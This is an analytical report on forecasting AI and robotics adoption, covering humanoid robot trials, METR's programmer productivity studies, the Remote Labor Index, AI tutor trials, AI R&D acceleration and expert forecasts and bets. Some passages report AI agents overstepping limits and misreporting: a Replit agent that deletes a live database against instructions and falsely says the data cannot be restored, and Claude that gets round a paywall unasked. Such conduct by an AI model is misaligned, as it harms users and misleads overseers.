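In 2026 BMW began testing the next model, Figure 03, on sorting parts into the order in which the assembly line needs them. A spokesperson said in Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg* that the aim was to validate the application, and gave no target for the number of robots. BMW is also trying a humanoid on wheels in battery and component production in Leipzig, according to Robotics & Automation News (2026). The further trials are better evidence that the first was useful than any video would be. But BMW already runs thousands of robots, and would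 presumably have ordered many humanoids if they had saved it money.

### Warehouses and Chinese factories

Digit, a humanoid made by the American company Agility, has the longest commercial record. At a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO, it lifts plastic boxes called totes off mobile robots and puts them on a conveyor. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) cites GXO's figure of more than 100,000 totes. The commercial agreement dates from June 2024 and Agility announced that total in November 2025, so Digit averaged about 280 totes per weekday. A person lifting one every 15 seconds would finish that many in 70 minutes. Digit's speed is unknown, because it may have spent much of the day waiting for totes.

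Agility also reports 65,000 hours of operation. According to Nexithon Technologies, the company's stock-market filing shows three robots at its flagship customer. Three robots running day and night would need about two and a half years to reach that total, so many of the hours probably come from other sites or from testing. The filing also shows revenue of $174,362 for the first half of 2026, roughly what eight warehouse workers earn in six months at $20 an hour.

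GXO's plans are much larger. It plans to put Digit in two more American warehouses from early 2027, according to EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (2026). It may also take up to 1,000 robots from another maker, Apptronik, over four years, but only if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). A forecaster should not count such an agreement as deployment, because it reflects what the buyer hopes for.

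The same caution applies to factory capacity. UBTech, a Chinese maker, opened a plant in September 2026 that is meant to build over 10,000 robots a year, according to Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026). Executives at AgiBot, the market leader, called 2026 the first year of large-scale deployment in China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). Neither claim includes an intervention rate. The most useful Chinese figure comes from UBTech, which has no reason to understate its robots' productivity. Early in 2026 it admitted to the Financial Times that its latest factory model was only 30 to 50% as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks, such as stacking boxes.

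### Robots at home

Common household robots do one job. The best known is the Roomba vacuum cleaner, whose maker, iRobot, has sold more than 50 million home robots. A Roomba needs no hands, and its owner clears socks off the floor first, so even at home, people arrange the space around the robot.

1X's household humanoid, NEO, is far more ambitious. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month, and 1X promised to make the first deliveries in 2026. If NEO can't do a chore, the owner can let a 1X employee control it remotely. No regulator collects intervention rates for household robots the way California does for robotaxis, so outsiders can't tell how much of the housework NEO does by itself. Agility, which would gain from a home market, calls home robots a distant goal, according to *Agility Robotics halka açılıyor, Digit öne çıkıyor* (Küstür, 2026).

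### Touch

Brooks, who co-founded iRobot, predicts that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He gave his reasons in a September 2025 essay. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, which detect pressure, vibration and the start of a slip. When the Swedish neuroscientist Roland Johansson numbed a volunteer's fingertips, the volunteer took nearly 30 seconds to pick up and light a match, instead of about seven, despite being able to see the match and move every finger normally. Humanoid companies train their robots largely on video and on recordings of people steering robots, which show how hands move but mostly leave out touch. Brooks adds that engineers spent decades learning to record sound and images before neural networks could learn from them, and that there is no comparable tradition of recording touch.

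But a robot may not need a human sense of touch to do a particular job. Amazon's Vulcan robot senses force and uses a pair of paddles to push goods into crowded fabric shelves. Amazon's researchers reported in 2025 that it had stowed more than 500,000 items in a working warehouse at about human speed. It can handle around three-quarters of the items Amazon stocks, and people handle the rest. Robots will probably become useful for handling objects one job at a time, well before any robot has a hand as versatile as a person's.

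### The shortage of data

Language models learned from text that people had already written, but there was no similar record of how people use their hands. In August 2025 Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, estimated in *Science Robotics* that a person would need 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, and argued that robots have no comparable body of training data. Reading 13 trillion words at 250 words a minute without a break would take about 99,000 years, close to his estimate.

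Generalist said in November 2025 that it had 270,000 hours of real handling data, or 31 years, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, the company would need nearly 1,700 years to reach Goldberg's figure. If the rate doubled every year, it would get there in about 11 years, roughly when Brooks's forecast ends. The timeline therefore depends far more on the assumed growth rate than on the size of the gap. An hour of handling is not equivalent to an hour of reading, and nobody knows how many hours a robot needs.

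Goldberg's remedy is to use conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, and then collect data from them as they work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, does this with parcel-sorting machines. But customers will buy only robots that are already reliable. a16z gives the example of a robot that picks up objects correctly 95% of the time. With 1,000 picks a day, it fails 50 times. At five minutes each, clearing those failures would take someone more than four hours. Factories typically want better than 99.9%. The failures may also cluster. A robot that never fails on familiar objects but fails half the time on the 10% that are unfamiliar would also score 95%, but a customer with unusual stock would see a much lower success rate.

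### Falls and broken forearms

Cutting the power makes a fixed robot arm safe, but it makes a two-legged robot fall over. Brooks warns that videos of small robots falling harmlessly are misleading, because a robot of the same design at twice the height weighs eight times as much. He advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot, and predicts that such robots will remain unsafe to be near without new kinds of mechanism.

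Agility is about to test this prediction. It says Digit 5, which it unveiled in September 2026, can work right next to people without barriers (Le Fil Robotique, *Le Digit 5 d'Agility gagne de nouvelles jambes*, 2026), but GXO's new sites will start with the older Digit 4. 1X has tried to reduce the danger by keeping NEO's weight to about 30 kg. Certification is a further obstacle because, as a16z points out, the main safety standards are written for programmed robots whose behaviour engineers can analyse, and have no clear provisions for robots that learned their behaviour from data.

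Wear is less discussed. Figure 02's forearm failed more often than any other part at BMW because it packed three joints, cables and electronics into a small, hot space. heise online's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s* describes the redesign, in which the main computer controls the wrist motors directly. Figure AI doesn't say how often the forearm broke. IFR assumes an industrial robot lasts about twelve years, or 48,000 hours at two shifts a day. Figure AI retired Figure 02 after 1,250 hours in the plant, so no one has yet shown that a humanoid can last long enough to pay for itself.

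### The builders' reply to Brooks

Companies that build large robot models argue that broad experience can make up for much of a robot's missing sense of touch. They train one model on data from many robots and tasks, along with images and text from the internet, and then adapt it. The best evidence comes from Physical Intelligence's 2025 tests in unfamiliar homes. Only about 400 hours of the training data came from mobile robots doing housework, in around 100 homes. The model improved as training homes were added, and with about 100 it performed nearly as well as one trained in the test homes. However, the score was the share of steps completed, so a robot could score well without finishing the chore.

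In December 2025 the company tested its robots on awkward chores that the roboticist Benjie Holson had proposed as a challenge, such as turning a sock the right way out and using a key. After extra training on each chore, the robots succeeded in about half of their attempts. A model with the same extra training but no previous robot experience almost always failed. Earlier experience clearly helps with new tasks, but the robots' success rate was still far below 99.9%.

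Robot builders have begun to accept part of Brooks's criticism. Figure 03, for example, has touch sensors in its hands and cameras in its palms. Large models are also moving out of the laboratory. HumanoidMegaHub reports that Amazon runs a model with 62 billion parameters on 500 robots.

Brooks is right about the record so far. His confidence about 2036 is harder to justify, because it assumes that ten years of rapidly growing investment will not produce good touch sensors and the data to go with them. He also has a commercial interest, since his company Robust.AI makes wheeled warehouse robots. The word "pathetic" is too vague to test. A better criterion would be whether a robot with general-purpose hands can pick 95% of a large warehouse's items at a person's pace for a month, with less than one intervention per thousand picks.

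### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make computers match adults at draughts or intelligence tests than to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This is now called Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning has had little time to evolve. Seeing and moving feel easy to us because we don't notice the difficult processing the brain does for them.

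The contrast in 2026 is greater than Moravec could have expected. AI agents have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, while METR estimated a model's time horizon for making coffee with a robot at two minutes. But some physical skills don't fit the paradox well. Computer vision is now good enough for cars to drive themselves through cities, and a humanoid has run a half-marathon faster than any person. Running is an old skill in evolutionary terms, but it turned out to be much easier for robots than folding laundry, partly because engineers can simulate a foot striking the ground far more accurately than fingers gathering cloth.

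The robot's body is also part of the difficulty. NEO loaded the dishwasher slowly even though a person was steering it, so the slowness came at least partly from its hands, its sensors and the remote link, not from a lack of intelligence. A better model alone would not fix the hardware or the link.

The famous contrasts between what is easy for people and what is easy for machines are selected examples, as flight and fusion are. Many other tasks are easy for both or hard for both.

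A shortage of data would explain much of the same pattern that evolution does, because people wrote down their reasoning but not their movements. If data is the main obstacle, dexterity should keep improving as companies record more hours of work, whereas if handling objects is intrinsically harder than reasoning, progress should slow while robots are still much less dexterous than people. a16z sees growing evidence that robot models improve predictably with more data, but that evidence comes from research, and nobody has published comparable evidence from robots doing months of paid work.

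## AI agents in real work

There is evidence from months of paid work by AI agents that use computers. Most of it concerns programming, where businesses adopted agents early and software records who changed what and when.

### Programmers who were slower with AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, which METR ran in the first half of 2025. METR recruited 16 programmers who had contributed to large open-source projects for five years on average. Each programmer listed jobs that their project needed, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each job. METR paid them $150 an hour to work on 246 jobs, which took two hours on average. When they used AI, they mostly used Cursor,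 a code editor with AI built in, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The programmers took 19% longer to finish jobs when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning who read the study design in advance forecast even larger reductions, of 39% and 38% respectively.

The programmers were free to ignore the AI, so anyone who could tell when it would help should not have lost time by having it. Becker and colleagues tested 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, partly using 143 hours of screen recordings, and found support for five: the programmers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew the code very well, the projects were large and complicated, many of the AI's suggestions were unusable, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.

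METR's trial is good evidence about experts working on familiar code in early 2025, but weak evidence about anyone else. In an earlier experiment that Becker and colleagues cite, programmers using AI finished a task 56% faster, but the task was to write a very basic web server, and the model's training data probably included many like it. The average task in METR's trial was also about twice as long as the best model's time horizon in March 2025.

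### Why the trial became hard to repeat

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* but consider them unreliable.

| | Early 2025 | Late 2025, returning programmers | Late 2025, new programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
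| Change in time with AI | 19% longer | 18% shorter | 4% shorter |
| Confidence interval | 2% to 39% longer | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Taken at face value, the later figures are compatible with no effect. But more programmers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they held back some jobs for the same reason. One admitted avoiding any job that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

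A few such omissions can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a programmer has nine two-hour jobs on which AI saves 10% of the time, and one 20-hour job that AI cuts to two hours. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to about 18, a saving of 52%. If the programmer leaves the long job out of the trial, the measured saving is 10%. METR thinks the omissions affected only a minority of programmers and jobs, which limits the error, but those programmers are probably the ones who gain most from AI.

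Time also became harder to measure because people ran several agents at once or did something else while an agent worked. METR concluded that AI had probably begun to speed these programmers up, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much.

One solution is to give everyone the same job and compare two AI models, so that nobody has to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training models. METR randomly assigned them to use either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or its later model Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. The comparison shows how much better one model is than the other on that job, but not how much either helps compared with working without AI.

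Surveys are cheaper than trials, but the first trial gives good reason to distrust them. In early 2026 METR asked 349 technical workers how AI had affected their work. The median answer was that it made them three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording. The gap makes sense because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as making a nonessential interactive chart. METR's staff, who know the 2025 result, reported the smallest gains. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two questions. It could see the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase in value.

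### More code without much more software

A programmer who writes code faster helps an employer only if the rest of the company can keep up. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied this using records of about 300 million work events at 718 companies from January 2021 to March 2026. It compared companies that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. The timing depended partly on how long each company spent on security checks, legal approval and small trials, which probably has little to do with how fast it was growing anyway.

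Chen and Stratton found that after companies adopted coding agents, their programmers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. The number of finished pieces of work rose slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. The researchers also checked whether the pieces had become larger and found no sign that they had.

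They trace the shortfall to code review, in which a colleague checks a change before it goes live. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent code back more often. If programmers submit 130 changes a week instead of 100, but their colleagues can properly check only 105, output rises by 5%. METR found the same problem when project maintainers rejected code that had passed its tests. The problem may ease as agents write cleaner code or take over more of the reviewing. The data predate most of the 2026 models.

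### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether an agent can deliver a finished job without a human colleague. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organization, built it with the data company Scale AI from real commissions in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the test has 240 projects, which represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. The agent gets the client's brief and files. Human judges compare its result with the one a paid professional delivered, and the agent passes if a reasonable client would find its work at least as good.

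United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* reports the first scores, from 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the latest scores, from less than eight months later.

| Agent | Share of projects passed | Projects implied, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 1.7% | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 2.1% | 5 |
| Manus (2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
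| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) | 8.3% | 20 |
| Fable 5 (2026) | 15.8% | 38 |

A rise from six projects to 38 is far too large to be chance, but some of it comes from a better set-up rather than better models. The newer agents could use more than 30 professional programs, worked for up to 24 hours, and had a second agent to criticize their work, because agents tend to rate their own too highly. The improvement still counts, because a customer could buy much the same set-up.

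Cost is a further obstacle. The average project is worth about $600, and Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 for each. If a client tried Fable 5 first on every project and hired a professional whenever it failed, a 15.8% success rate would save about $95 per project on average, assuming the agent does equally well on cheap and expensive projects. If the agent spent more than that, the client would lose money even before paying someone to check the work. If it spent the full $150, it would have to succeed on a quarter of projects for the client to break even. A client who knew which kinds of project suited the agent could do much better.

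Project length is a poor guide to which projects agents can complete. Their success rates were no lower on projects that had taken people longer, so the Center for AI Safety decided not to calculate time horizons. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but they couldn't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

Checking agents' work is hard to automate as well. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its pass rate for older models matched that of human judges. The AI judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human judges did. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to model a redesigned bathroom and produce realistic pictures of it. It used an image generator to make a good-looking picture, but the 3D model was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a judge has to open the model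 in the right program, and agents are still bad at operating such programs.

Even a much higher score would not show that agents can replace freelancers altogether. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, while much of a professional's job is working out what the client wants.

### What people use AI for

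*Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), by the Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, compares the tasks AI could do in theory with the tasks people actually give it. The theoretical measure comes from a 2023 study that rated whether a language model, alone or with extra software, could at least halve the time a task takes. For actual use, Massenkoff and McCrory counted tasks that appeared often enough in work-related conversations with Claude, and gave more weight to those Claude did with little human involvement. In computing and mathematical occupations, the theoretical measure covered 94% of tasks and actual use covered 33%.

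Deployment lag probably explains only part of the difference. The ratings were opinions about what a model should be able to do, and nobody tested the model on most of the tasks. Massenkoff and McCrory could see only Claude's traffic, so a task that people usually take to ChatGPT would seem to be done without AI. Other errors can make the measured difference too small. Someone may ask Claude for help and discard the answer, and the ratings predate modern agents, so they may miss tasks that AI can now do.

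Use of AI agents is growing quickly. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, now average 20 hours a week with it, and that the share of GitHub projects with signs of agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. These figures measure adoption rather than productivity. The programmers in METR's first trial would have counted as satisfied users even though AI tools slowed them down.

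### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, was building an application with an agent from the coding platform Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it.

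The agent ignored an instruction not to make changes, but the damage was also possible because the agent could run any command on the live database and the ban was stated only in a conversation. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced that the platform would automatically keep the development and live databases separate.

More reliable models make this kind of accident rarer but don't rule it out. An agent that runs 1,000 commands a day and obeys a ban 99.99% of the time will break it about once every ten days. Separate databases protect the customer no matter how often the agent breaks the ban. Deployment readiness therefore depends on both the model and the permissions and backups around it, which a company can sometimes fix in days.

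### Three trials of AI tutors

In trials in schools and universities, results can vary widely between settings. In Sierra Leone, Google DeepMind tested eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with a tutor based on its Gemini model (*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, June 2026). Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress there. A gain of that size would move an average pupil to about the 60th percentile. The strongest pupils gained the most.

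*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, August 2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used Khan Academy, an online learning site, with an AI tutor. Pupils seldom used the tutor, so the gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy alone. The trial is good evidence that making a tool available isn't enough to get children to use it, but we can't learn much from it about how well the tutor teaches.

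*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu et al., October 2026) compared sections of the same course across 30 instructors at a US university. Students with access to an AI tutor had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile. They may have used the tutor for work they would have learned from doing themselves, although grades alone can't confirm this.

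The three trials used different tutors, subjects and age groups, so they don't isolate the effect of the setting. The teacher's role is a plausible reason for the strong results in Sierra Leone, but Google was also testing its own product. Although all of the tutors could explain a maths problem, a forecaster who had seen only one of the trials would have badly mispredicted the results of the other two.

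### Faster research at Anthropic

AI companies report the largest effects. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had earlier, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this increase that coding agents at least doubled how much an Anthropic researcher gets done. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it.

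For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR staff then spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

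The public part of the case rests on an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

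METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought that other factors had played a larger part in late 2025. If Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its old pace, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, it would still be progressing at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help.

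Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR disclosed that "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" had been removed. The missing material includes estimates of progress in algorithms, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic explained that publishing it could speed up other developers. That reason is plausible, but the public has to rely on METR's judgement. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's team had some internal disagreements. METR took no payment for the work, but it needs the companies' cooperation for future access.

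The estimate is more credible because METR wasn't simply repeating Anthropic's account; it criticized the company's public risk report from August for understating the acceleration. The estimate is also supported by METR's own time horizons, whose doubling time has roughly halved. But both the horizons and the index mostly cover tasks with checkable answers.

Doubling the pace of progress would require a much larger effect on researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who took no part in METR's assessment, reasons as follows. Progress comes from better algorithms as well as from bigger training runs. If training runs grow no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. Cotra treats these as equally important:

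research output = √(labour × computing)

If computing is held fixed, tripling output takes nine times the labour, so AI would have to add the equivalent of four to nine times the original labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times because the easier discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

The tenfold figure depends heavily on the formula. If labour had an exponent of 0.7 rather than 0.5, a two- to threefold improvement would need only about 2.7 to 4.8 times the labour. The staff's reports add little support, because people have misjudged this sort of gain before. METR gave little weight to a survey of Anthropic's staff in an earlier review for that reason, and because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Cotra's reasoning explains how staff could feel ten times as fast while the company moves only twice as fast. Experiments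 would limit the company's speed, much as code review did in Chen and Stratton's companies.

METR understood that AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track how their researchers divide their time, how many researchers they have, and how they split spending between staff and computing. These figures would show how far AI had replaced human labour, and companies might be able to publish them without revealing their methods.

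### Why laboratories come first

An AI laboratory can use a model before anyone else can buy it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that the leading companies have stronger models than the public ones, and that the acceleration in AI R&D is much harder to see without those models. A hospital can start adopting a model only once it goes on sale, and then has to find a supplier, check how the system protects patients' records, connect it to old software, train staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. A bank has similar work to do, and its regulators also expect it to test and document the models it relies on.

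Mistakes also do less harm in a laboratory. If an agent sets up an experiment wrongly, the company usually loses some computing time, and a researcher can rerun it. A wrong dose or a misdirected payment hurts somebody who never agreed to a trial, and may be irreversible. The hospital therefore needs more nines of reliability before it can remove the human check, and by the 3/*n* rule it needs a much longer record to confirm them.

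AI research is also unusually easy to check, because researchers can measure whether a new training method improves scores. Those who use an agent know how it works and can repair it, or have colleagues train the next version on its failures, whereas a doctor who finds a fault can only report it to the supplier and wait for a fix. AI laboratories also have more to gain from a slightly better agent, because it helps them build the next one.

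Laboratories have these problems too. OpenAI's agents still failed most of the longer tasks its researchers gave them. Agents in a laboratory can also harm outsiders. Bot Mutiny reports that Claude, while working on a statistics project inside Anthropic, got around a paywall to collect vote counts from Georgia, which nobody had asked it to do. It saw no individual voters' records. The incident would be much more serious if a hospital's agent did the same with a patient database.

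## Expert surveys and settled bets

One way to forecast AI is to ask researchers who follow it closely, because they can weigh demonstrations, benchmarks, field records and unpublished results together. But their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded, and most of them never learn how accurate their forecasts were. People who bet money or publish dated predictions leave a record that others can score.

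### Two dates for almost the same event

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed people who had published at one of six leading AI research venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 of them, about 15% of those invited, replied in October 2023.

AI Impacts asked some respondents when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averages gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence would be feasible by 2047 and that full automation of labor would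 be feasible by 2116.

Both dates are forecasts of feasibility, since both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". The 69 years between them are therefore not a forecast of the delay between building such machines and using them. The two events are also nearly the same, because an occupation consists of tasks. If machines could do every task better than people by 2047, it should not take until 2116 for them to be able to do every occupation.

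Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap. Only the first question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the second, people had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about real jobs may have made full automation seem further off. Some may have pictured physical work for occupations but not for tasks, or thought about adoption despite being told not to. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the 2016 round, in which 352 researchers put full automation 122 years away. The gap was more than sixty years in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds.

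The answer format also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents gave the probability that a milestone would arrive within a fixed number of years, and the other half gave the year in which it would reach a fixed probability. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was 34 years away (2057) in the first group's answers and 17 years away (2040) in the second's. The headline date of 2047 combines the two, and nobody knows which format gives better forecasts.

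The date also moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, after moving only one year in the previous six. ChatGPT came out between the two rounds. But the dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average. Researchers' dates for the major milestones may reflect a general impression of how fast AI is progressing more than any calculation.

A newer survey comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly questions a panel of experts, along with "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting world events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May 2026 about a commercial AI system that could outperform most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of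 the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050. Together these answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050, so quoting 2050 alone makes the experts sound more confident than they were.

### Asking about use

The same panel also answers questions about adoption. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among 339 experts, the median forecast was for driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030. The experts also expected generative AI to assist in 18% of American working hours by then.

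The question about rides is unusually precise because it counted only trips in cars at level 4 or above. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives the starting share as 0.27% in the last quarter of 2024. The median expert forecast 7.3% for 2027, which is equivalent to the share tripling every year. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helped to write the panel's report, instead doubled the share every year, which gave 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030.

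Mayland thought the other experts had allowed too little for regulation and for the work of opening one city after another. He compared AI's capabilities to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly.

Waymo's growth so far favours Mayland. The company gave about 150,000 rides a week in late 2024 and more than half a million in November 2026. If the total number of trips has stayed about the same and other driverless services are still small, the driverless share is now about 0.9%. Doubling every year since 2024 would have brought it to 1.1%, and tripling to 2.4%. The experts' forecast for 2030 could still come true, but only if driverless rides more than double every year from now on.

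The forecast about working hours started from a less certain figure, an estimate that AI assisted in 2% of hours, which was later revised to between 1.6% and 6.6%. The median expert gave a 75% chance that the share would reach at least 9% by 2030. AI assistance doesn't necessarily improve the work, as METR's first trial with programmers showed.

Forecasters can expect AI to become much more capable and still expect modest economic effects. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median respondent in each of five groups, including economists and employees of AI companies, expected substantial advances in capability by 2030. The same respondents expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with 2.0% in a typical official forecast.

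### Christiano's lost bets

Few survey forecasts have reached their target dates, but several bets on driverless cars have. In early 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, bet at even odds that the public would be able to hail driverless rides in ten American cities by July 2023. He put the chance at 60%, and made about a dozen similar bets because almost everyone he spoke to disagreed. By then, only Phoenix clearly qualified.

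The Brier score, a common way to score a forecast, is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The event didn't happen, so Christiano's 60% scores 0.36, a forecast of 50% scores 0.25, and a sceptic's 10% scores 0.01. But one event is weak evidence about who is the better forecaster. Christiano had given a 40% chance to what happened and the sceptic 90%, so the result favours the sceptic by only 2.25 to 1. Christiano concluded that he should have said 30% to 40%, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%.

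In July 2023 Christiano made a new forecast, giving a median of roughly January 2026 for public driverless rides in ten of the fifty largest American cities. Waymo was operating in ten metropolitan areas by March 2026. On a strict reading the milestone came a little later, because the five cities that Brooks lists as Waymo's plans for 2026 include Orlando, which isn't among the fifty largest, and San Antonio, where Waymo opened its service to everyone only in October. Even so, the forecast missed by only months, and Christiano said when he made it that he knew nothing about the industry beyond public announcements.

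Public and private forecasts about driverless cars seem to have differed greatly. Brooks keeps a list of twenty predictions executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and none had come true. Yet the three people Christiano knew who worked on self-driving cars thought even a 50% chance by 2023 was crazy. Unlike an engineer talking to a friend, an executive raising money or selling cars has reasons to name an early date.

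### A nap between Washington and Philadelphia

In November 2010 two journalists, Timothy Lee and Ryan Avent, argued about whether Avent's baby daughter would ever need to learn to drive. *A Bet* (Lee, 2010) set out the terms of the $500 wager that followed. Avent would win if, on his daughter's sixteenth birthday in 2026, someone without a driving licence could get into a self-driving car in Washington, give an address in Philadelphia, fall asleep and wake up there three or four hours later. The trip had to be legal, and the car had to be generally available to buy or hire, with nobody guiding it from inside or remotely.

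Lee won the bet when it came due in March 2026, as he reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). Waymo was giving half a million rides a week that month, but nobody could take one from Washington to Philadelphia. Even if its cars had covered that route, the ban on remote guidance might have ruled Waymo out. If the bet had been about napping in a driverless taxi across part of one city, Avent would have won more than five years early, in Phoenix.

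Lee's forecast was more accurate than his reasons for it. He expected liability and timid regulators to delay the cars, and thought politicians would begin to debate the rules seriously only once prototypes were about as safe as human drivers. Texas and Arizona allowed cars with nobody at the wheel years before Waymo had driven enough miles to show that its cars were that safe. An episode of Lee's podcast, *AI Summer*, that looks back on the bet describes him as right for the wrong reasons. Logistics and a long tail of unusual situations had held the cars back more than regulation had. Winning a bet is therefore weak support for the theory behind it, especially when any one of several obstacles would have been enough to win it.

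A stricter bet is still open. In *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, the programmer Jeff Atwood describes his $10,000 bet, for charity, with John Carmack, who helped create the video game Doom. Carmack bet that level 5 cars will be commercially available for passengers in major cities by the start of 2030. Level 5 means driving in all conditions, so Carmack could still lose if Waymo offered level 4 rides in every major American city.

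### Brooks marks his own predictions

On 1 January 2018 Rodney Brooks published a long list of predictions, with dates, about self-driving cars, AI and robots, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In January 2026 he judged that they had held up well and that he had been slightly too optimistic overall.

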